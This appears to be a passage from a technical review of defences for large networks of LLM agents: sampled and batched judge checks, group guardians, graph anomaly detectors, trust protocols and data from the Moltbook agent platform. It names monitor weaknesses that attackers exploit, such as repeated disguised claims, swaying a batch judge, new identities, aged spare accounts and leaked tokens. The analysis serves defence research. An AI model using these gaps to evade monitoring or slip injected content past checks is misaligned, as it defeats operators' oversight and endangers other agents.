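*Agent Capsules* (2026) divides a call into repeated input, a fixed delay and output. Putting several messages in one call reduces only the first two. If 400 of the 614 input tokens in each check are instructions, checking ten messages together would cut input by 59% but the total price by only 17%. A malicious message could also try to influence the judge's verdict on the others in its batch.

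### Checking a random sample

Random sampling cuts costs in direct proportion. Suppose the monitor checks a share s of messages and an attacker sends k harmful ones. The chance that it checks at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The judge may still fail to recognize the message. Let r be its hit rate. If its errors on one attacker are fully correlated, it either recognizes all of that attacker's messages or none, and the chance of catching the attacker is:

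r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ]

If the errors are independent, each message has its own chance sr of being caught, which gives:

1 − (1 − sr)ᵏ

With s = 10% and r = 80%:

| Harmful messages | At least one checked | Caught, correlated errors | Caught, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 70% | 81% |
| 50 | 99% | 80% | 98% |

With correlated errors, the chance cannot exceed 80%, however many messages the attacker sends. Real judges probably fall in between, but an attacker who repeats one well-disguised claim will be close to the correlated case.

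Sampling therefore helps catch persistent attackers but does little against one that needs only a single message to steal a password. It is also slow, because at a 10% sampling rate, nine harmful messages get through on average before the monitor checks one, and each may infect another agent. When agents broadcast the same text to several others, checking each text once is better. If 10,000 agents each broadcast one text over five links, this takes 10,000 checks and covers everything, while sampling 10% of the edges takes 5,000 checks and leaves most copies unread.

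### Watching hubs and boundaries

An operator can also monitor only some of the links. In the hierarchy of 10,000 workers and 1,000 team leads described earlier, only 2,220 of the 22,220 directed links between agents lie above the team leads. Checking just those costs $1.37 per round instead of $13.76. An attack could still take over all eleven agents in a team, but it would have to pass a check to reach another team by message.

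Finding the right places to watch requires measuring traffic. When Destefanis and Aste named one agent as coordinator, that agent didn't become a hub, and the others kept writing to each other directly. A guardian that watched only the coordinator would have missed most of the messages.

### One guardian per group

Guardians can form a hierarchy. Suppose 10,000 agents work in groups of ten, and each group's guardian reads ten 500-token messages per round and writes a 200-token report. Each supervisor reads the reports from ten guardians and writes its own, and so on up to a single supervisor at the top. The 1,000 guardians cost about $2.00 per round and the 111 supervisors add another $0.12, not counting the instructions given to guardians and supervisors. The total cost grows in proportion to the number of agents.

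The guardians can compare agents within a group, but this covers only 45,000 of the 50 million pairs. Grouping agents by the code or data they share would cover many more of the pairs that matter. Problems between groups would remain, and even honest agents struggle with those. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tests, eight agents each wrote one step of a calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents discussed rounding each time but never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end.

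The content of the guardians' reports may matter more than the number of levels. In ORBIT's file-name attack, one guardian would have to report that a function no longer checks file names, and another that new code calls this function. Reports that list only suspicious behavior would probably leave out both facts, so the supervisor could not connect them.

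## Networks whose members and links keep changing

Assigning one guardian to each group, or a monitor to each hub, works only while the operator knows which agents are in the network and which of them communicate with each other. The agents, their links, their jobs and the models they run on can all change while the network is running.

### Four kinds of change

**Links between agents.** The G-Safeguard paper infers that its defense would cope with changing links but doesn't test this. A detector trained on past traffic may encounter agents that receive messages from far more or far fewer senders than any in its training data. A guardian that reads every message doesn't have this problem, but one that watches only certain links will miss traffic that moves to others. Changing links don't weaken a vaccinated agent's resistance, but they give an attack more chances to spread. An infected agent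 with three fixed contacts can directly infect at most three others, while one that gets three new contacts every round can reach 30 in ten rounds.

**Agents that join or leave.** A detector has only one or two replies from a newcomer to judge, and a guardian that keeps a log for each agent starts with an empty log for the newcomer. Newcomers can also lower the share of vaccinated agents. In the earlier *AgentWorm* example, the operator had to vaccinate 62.5% of the agents to stop the attack. If unvaccinated newcomers replace a random 5% of agents each round, a fully vaccinated network falls below that level after ten rounds.

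**Roles and tasks.** When coders start doing legal work, a detector that has learned what coders normally write may flag them. A guardian whose rules were written for the old job will block actions the new job requires. A vaccine can cause the same problem. One of the laboratory vaccines described a suspicious request to send microscopes to an outside address, and an agent with that memory might refuse similar requests after moving to the shipping department.

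Changing the agents' underlying model can change how every agent writes at once. XG-Guard's performance on one memory attack, for example, fell from near-perfect to worse than guessing, probably because the agents ran on a newer model. A guardian may also be too weak to judge agents that have moved to a much stronger model. Memory vaccines worked well with some models but not others, and a vaccine trained into a model's weights is lost when the operator replaces that model.

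### GUARDIAN: retraining during the conversation

Most graph detectors learn once and then stay fixed. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) describes one that keeps learning as the agents talk.

Like PropGuard, GUARDIAN draws a separate node for each agent in each round. An edge runs from an agent's node in one round to the node of every agent that reads its reply in the next. Each node carries an embedding of the agent's reply. The detector then works in four steps:

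1. A two-layer GNN combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbors, separately for each round.
2. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the rounds so far into one description of each agent.
3. Two decoders try to rebuild the current round from these descriptions. One reproduces the agents' replies as embeddings and the other reproduces the links between agents.
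4. The agent whose replies and links are hardest to rebuild gets the highest anomaly score. GUARDIAN removes that agent and all its links before the next round.

Training reduces both kinds of error, weighted by a constant α:

loss = α × (error in replies) + (1 − α) × (error in links)

A further term compresses the descriptions so they keep the main patterns and drop redundant detail. GUARDIAN needs no labeled attacks or separate training conversations. It learns from the earlier rounds of the same conversation, leaving out the agents it has already removed. An attacker it misses stays in the data and helps define what counts as normal.

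In one published example, four agents disagreed about a math problem. GUARDIAN removed the attacker after the first round and an honest agent with a wrong answer after the second. The remaining two agreed on the right answer.

GUARDIAN removes links only when it removes an agent, which is a poor fit for attacks that tamper with messages instead of controlling an agent. To test this kind of attack, the researchers corrupted every message that one honest agent received. Removing that agent stops the false claim from spreading, but the network also loses an honest agent.

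The main tests used four agents, and in one of them an attacker controlled a single agent, chosen at random. These are the shares of final answers that were correct with GPT-4o agents:

| Method | MMLU | Competition math | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without a defense | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| DyLAN | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 80.5% | 71.3% | 38.5% |
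| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% |

GUARDIAN and DyLAN both did far better than an undefended debate, although DyLAN selects the most useful agents and isn't a security tool. GUARDIAN beat DyLAN by only one to two points. Using the conversation history added about one point over a version that uses only the current round.

The average detection rate across all the tests was about 80%. A round counts as a detection if the removed agent was wrong or compromised, and early rounds count for more. The rate is therefore closer to precision than to the share of attackers caught, and about a fifth of the weighted removals were of agents that were neither wrong nor compromised.

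Zhou, Wang and Yang also varied the number of agents from three to seven. They describe the results as consistent across sizes, but on math problems the full version got worse as the group grew. These tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and had no attacker, so the only errors were the agents' own:

| Agents | Accuracy, current round only | Accuracy, full version | Calls, current round only | Calls, full version |
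|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.2% | 55.1% | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 49.3% | 56.2% | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 51.6% | 47.2% | 14.6 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 53.2% | 45.5% | 15.3 | 6.8 |

Shorter discussions may explain the decline in accuracy. With seven agents, the full version made fewer than half as many model calls per question as the simpler one, so its discussions may have ended before the agents corrected their mistakes. Accuracy did not decline this way on the other three sets of questions.

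GUARDIAN makes few model calls because removed agents stop making them. An undefended debate among seven agents took 14 calls per question. But GUARDIAN's detector has to be retrained every round, and its link decoder compares every pair of agents, which means 49 comparisons for seven agents and 100 million for 10,000.

Of the four kinds of change, GUARDIAN is best suited to changing links, because it builds a new graph every round. It also handles departures, although the only agents that left in the tests were those it removed. No agents joined during the tests, all agents in a task had the same role, and none switched models partway through. Retraining might help with a new role or model, but the first round after the change would still look unusual.

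### TodyComm: choosing new links every round

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes the links between agents. Before each round, it decides which agents should message which others, so that honest agents stop receiving messages from agents that have become adversarial.

TodyComm gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 for how useful it is to communicate with. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one round to the next, computes the score from the agent's replies, its neighbors' replies and the differences between them. TodyComm leaves out agents that score well below the average. It then considers the possible links in order of the product of the two agents' scores:

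value of a link = cᵢ × cⱼ

It adds each link unless the link would create a loop or exceed a limit on links per agent. The scores also determine how much each agent's answer counts in the final decision.

The system learns by trial and error from whether the final answer is right, so it needs training questions with known answers but no labels for attackers.

In the main tests, six GPT-4.1-nano agents worked for four rounds, and some began arguing for wrong answers in round 3 or 4. These are the results on MMLU:

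| Adversarial agents | Complete graph | AgentPrune | TodyComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 64.9% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| 3 of 6 | 46.6% | 55.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 of 6 | 41.4% | 53.4% | 64.7% |

AgentPrune removes links during training and then keeps the graph fixed. TodyComm beat it by about 3 points with two adversarial agents, 14 with three and 11 with four. However, AgentPrune did better on medical questions with two adversarial agents, getting 66.7% right compared with TodyComm's 61.0%.

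TodyComm still worked when most of the agents were adversarial, whereas BlindGuard, which compares each agent with the average, would probably flag the honest ones. TodyComm may have worked because every agent was honest for at least two rounds, so a sudden change of answer could reveal an attacker. That clue would be missing if an agent lied from the beginning.

Fan and colleagues also tested up to 20 agents. With about 60% of them adversarial, accuracy stayed between 63% and 71% at every size. It fell to 54.9% when 16 of the 20 were adversarial. Each agent used only 15% more tokens per round in the network of 20 than in a comparable network of six, because of the limit on links. But the researchers appear to have trained a new version for each size. Their only test of a system on a larger network than it was trained on went from four agents to six, and it lost at most two points on MMLU.

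The system was less reliable when several conditions changed at once. In one test with a different model, Qwen3-8B, the system was trained on science questions with 40% of the agents adversarial and attacks at a fixed time. It was then tested on MMLU questions with another type of attack, random timing and 70% of the agents adversarial. Accuracy was 45.1%, compared with about 60% after training under conditions close to those of the test.

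### Correcting false alarms without retraining

TodyComm handles agents that turn hostile, but a detector must also accept harmless new behavior. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in graphs of products, reviews and financial transactions.

They found that new but normal nodes cause two kinds of error. Detectors give these nodes high anomaly scores because the nodes look unfamiliar. The new nodes also raise their neighbors' scores, because a GNN mixes each node's description with its neighbors' descriptions. The more new neighbors a familiar node had, the more its score rose. In an agent network, adding accounting agents could therefore cause false alarms about the coding agents that read their messages.

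Their method, TUNE, leaves the trained detector unchanged and adjusts what goes into it. A small network computes a correction for each node's features x:

x′ = x + correction(x)

TUNE then describes each node twice, once using its neighbors and once using only the node's own features. A second small component, trained on nodes that look clearly normal, estimates what ordinary neighbors would have added to the second description. If the two descriptions still differ greatly after this estimate is added, that suggests unfamiliar neighbors have distorted the first one, so TUNE adjusts the correction to reduce the difference. This requires no labels.

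TUNE raised one common detector's average AUC on eight graphs from 71.6% to 76.9%, with gains ranging from 1.7 to 12.8 points. Pan and colleagues didn't test it on agent networks. They also added new kinds of normal node but no new kind of attack, so TUNE might make an unfamiliar attacker look normal too.

### What repeated exclusion does to honest agents

If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest agents in each round, its errors are independent, and every exclusion is permanent, only about 36% of honest agents (0.98⁵⁰) remain after 50 rounds, even without an attack.

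GUARDIAN seems to remove one agent per round, even when none is malicious. On biography questions, four agents made exactly nine calls per question, which fits four agents in the first round, three in the second and two in the third. At that rate, a network of 80 agents with no attackers would be down to 30 after 50 rounds. A network of 10,000 would lose only 0.5% of its agents in that time, but removing ten attackers from it would take at least ten rounds.

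Temporary exclusion avoids the steady decline. At a 2% false positive rate, an honest agent works for 50 rounds on average before the detector flags it. If it then sits out L rounds, its long-run share of time in the network is:

50/(50 + L)

Attackers also return. A detector that catches 95% of them per round lets an attacker act for an average of 1.05 rounds before each exclusion. The table also includes a rule that readmits agents only after they pass a review. The review clears 95% of honest agents and rejects 95% of attackers, and rejected agents can try again ten rounds later.

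| Rule | Honest agents' time in the network | Attackers' time in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 36% remain after 50 rounds, eventually none | Eventually none |
| Return after 10 rounds | 83% | 9.5% |
| Return after 50 rounds | 50% | 2.1% |
| Review every 10 rounds | 83% | 0.5% |

With the review, honest agents lose less than one percentage point, and the attackers' time falls by about 95%. A network of 10,000 agents would need about 174 reviews per round.

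These figures again assume independent errors. An honest specialist whose work triggers the detector in 90% of rounds would be active only 10% of the time under the ten-round rule. The review would have to correct how the detector classifies that agent as well as let it back in.

### How pruning changes what the detector sees next

Pruning also changes the graph that the detector analyzes in the next round. Suppose each agent starts with five senders and the detector permanently cuts off 2% of honest agents per round. After 50 rounds, agents have 1.8 senders on average, and 10% have none. A GNN trained on agents with five senders would then be classifying neighborhoods it rarely or never encountered in training.

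An attacker that the defense misses also gains influence when other senders are pruned. As one of five equally weighted senders, it supplies a fifth of the information that the GNN combines for the receiving agent. If pruning leaves only the attacker and one honest sender, the attacker supplies half. This could make the attack easier to detect, but the receiving agent also has fewer honest sources to contradict the false claim.

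Removing unusual agents can also narrow the definition of normal. Suppose a detector flags and removes the most unusual 2% of the remaining agents each round, and each agent's behavior stays about equally unusual throughout. After ten rounds, the detector has removed the most unusual 18% and begins to flag agents that started near the 82nd percentile. A fixed threshold avoids this, but a detector that retrains on the remaining agents, as GUARDIAN does, may also come to flag less unusual agents over time.

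### When excluded agents can return under new names

In an open network, no operator controls who joins, so an excluded attacker can return under a new identity. If identities are free and work immediately, the attacker misses at most a round or so after each exclusion. Honest agents that keep their names still disappear at the rate calculated above. They could also return under new names, but they would lose their good records.

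One response is to make newcomers wait before other agents trust them. With a wait of ten rounds, an attacker that the detector catches 95% of the time is active in about 9.5% of rounds, the same as under a ten-round exclusion. Even a permanent exclusion lasts only until the attacker re-enters under a new identity and completes the wait. An attacker can shorten this time by registering spare identities early, so that some or all of their waiting period has passed before it needs them.

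### AEP: learning whom to avoid

*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that belong to different owners and know only part of the network. Each agent keeps its own list of the others it has heard of. Before contacting any of them, it rules out those that are unreachable, on its blacklist or not trusted enough. It then ranks the rest by how relevant they are to the task and how useful their earlier answers were.

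The trust scores come from signed records of past interactions. An agent's trust depends on the ratings it receives, and ratings from trusted agents count for more. Each agent also gets a small minimum score. With N agents and a constant α between 0 and 1, the rule is:

trust = (1 − α)/N + α × (trust passed on by the agents that rate it)

In the published version, the trust scores add up to one, so the average score among N agents is 1/N, or about 0.06 with 16 agents and 0.0001 with 10,000. Unless the implementation rescales the scores, a minimum trust level that suits a small network would exclude almost every agent in a large one.

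Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested whether agents learn to avoid bad partners in a network with 16 honest agents working on coding tasks. The malicious agents looked normal until another agent contacted them, and then returned plausible but wrong information. In the first comparison system, agents contacted only partners they already knew. In the second, they broadcast requests to every agent they could reach. The table shows the share of contacts that were with malicious agents, early and late in the test, and how much the task score fell compared with a clean network:

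| Malicious agents | System | Early contacts | Late contacts | Fall in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Known partners | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| 10% | Broadcast | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 10% | AEP | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | Known partners | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| 40% | Broadcast | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35% |
| 40% | AEP | 50.0% | 0% | 3.5% |

With AEP, agents stopped contacting malicious partners entirely. Adding a message-screening model to the other two systems didn't change whom their agents contacted. The test may have been very small, though. AEP's early figures are exactly one in six and three in six, and the standard runs had only six tasks. The researchers also don't report how many honest agents lost contacts.

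A separate test ran AEP with 4, 16 or 64 honest agents and two malicious ones, one of which tried to insert harmful content. None of that agent's attempts succeeded with four honest agents, but between 4.1% and 5.4% did with 64, depending on the task, even though the attackers' share of the network had fallen from a third to 3%. In the two comparison systems, every attempt succeeded. AEP's token use per coding task rose from 6,000 in the smallest network to 19,200 in the largest.

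The simulated agents could leave and rejoin, but the tests didn't include blacklisted agents that returned under new identities. AEP blacklists identities, which agents can create for themselves. It slows newcomers down by reducing trust in agents whose connections it hasn't verified. But the verification is a signed handshake that proves only that an agent controls its identity and can be reached, so a returning attacker can also pass it.

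### Moltbook: an open network with few regular members

Moltbook shows that only a small share of an open network's members may take part regularly. It is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents set up by people post, comment and vote. According to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), over a million agents registered in the first week.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of the 1.5 million registered by then, had posted or commented. The number of newly active agents had already fallen to a few tens per day.

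*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed the platform for nearly five months and collected 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents. Only 30,076 of those agents, or about 17%, ran on a regular schedule, wrote at least ten times and had accounts at least 15 days old. A defense that needed that much history could therefore judge only about one in six of the agents that posted or commented. A waiting period would also shut out any honest newcomer that left before it ended, and an attacker could let spare accounts age among more than a million silent ones.

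The links are also sparse and unstable. In *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,335 agents, only 2.9% of the links between agents went both ways, and about two-thirds of posts received no comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no agents that stayed at the center of the network from day to day. An operator trying to immunize or monitor the hubs would have to keep finding new ones.

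Normal behavior also drifted. Lai and colleagues found that individual agents' writing became less varied over the weeks and slightly more similar to other agents'. The same agents tended to stay unusual, with their rankings correlating at about 0.7 from one week to the next. A detector that flags unusual writing would therefore keep flagging many of the same honest agents, so its errors would be far from independent. It might also silence agents that benefit the platform, since other agents wrote more varied text in communities with more of these unusual agents.

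Comparing agents only with others in the same role would be difficult on Moltbook. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their description. They also found leaked access keys and login tokens, which could let an attacker take over an account and its good record.

The platform has some control over what agents do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes math puzzles that agents must solve before their posts appear and limits on how often they can post. These measures slow an attacker with many accounts but don't reveal who owns the accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they run. A platform could use such a checklist to give every newcomer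 a security warning or a vaccine, although an attacker's agents could skip that step.
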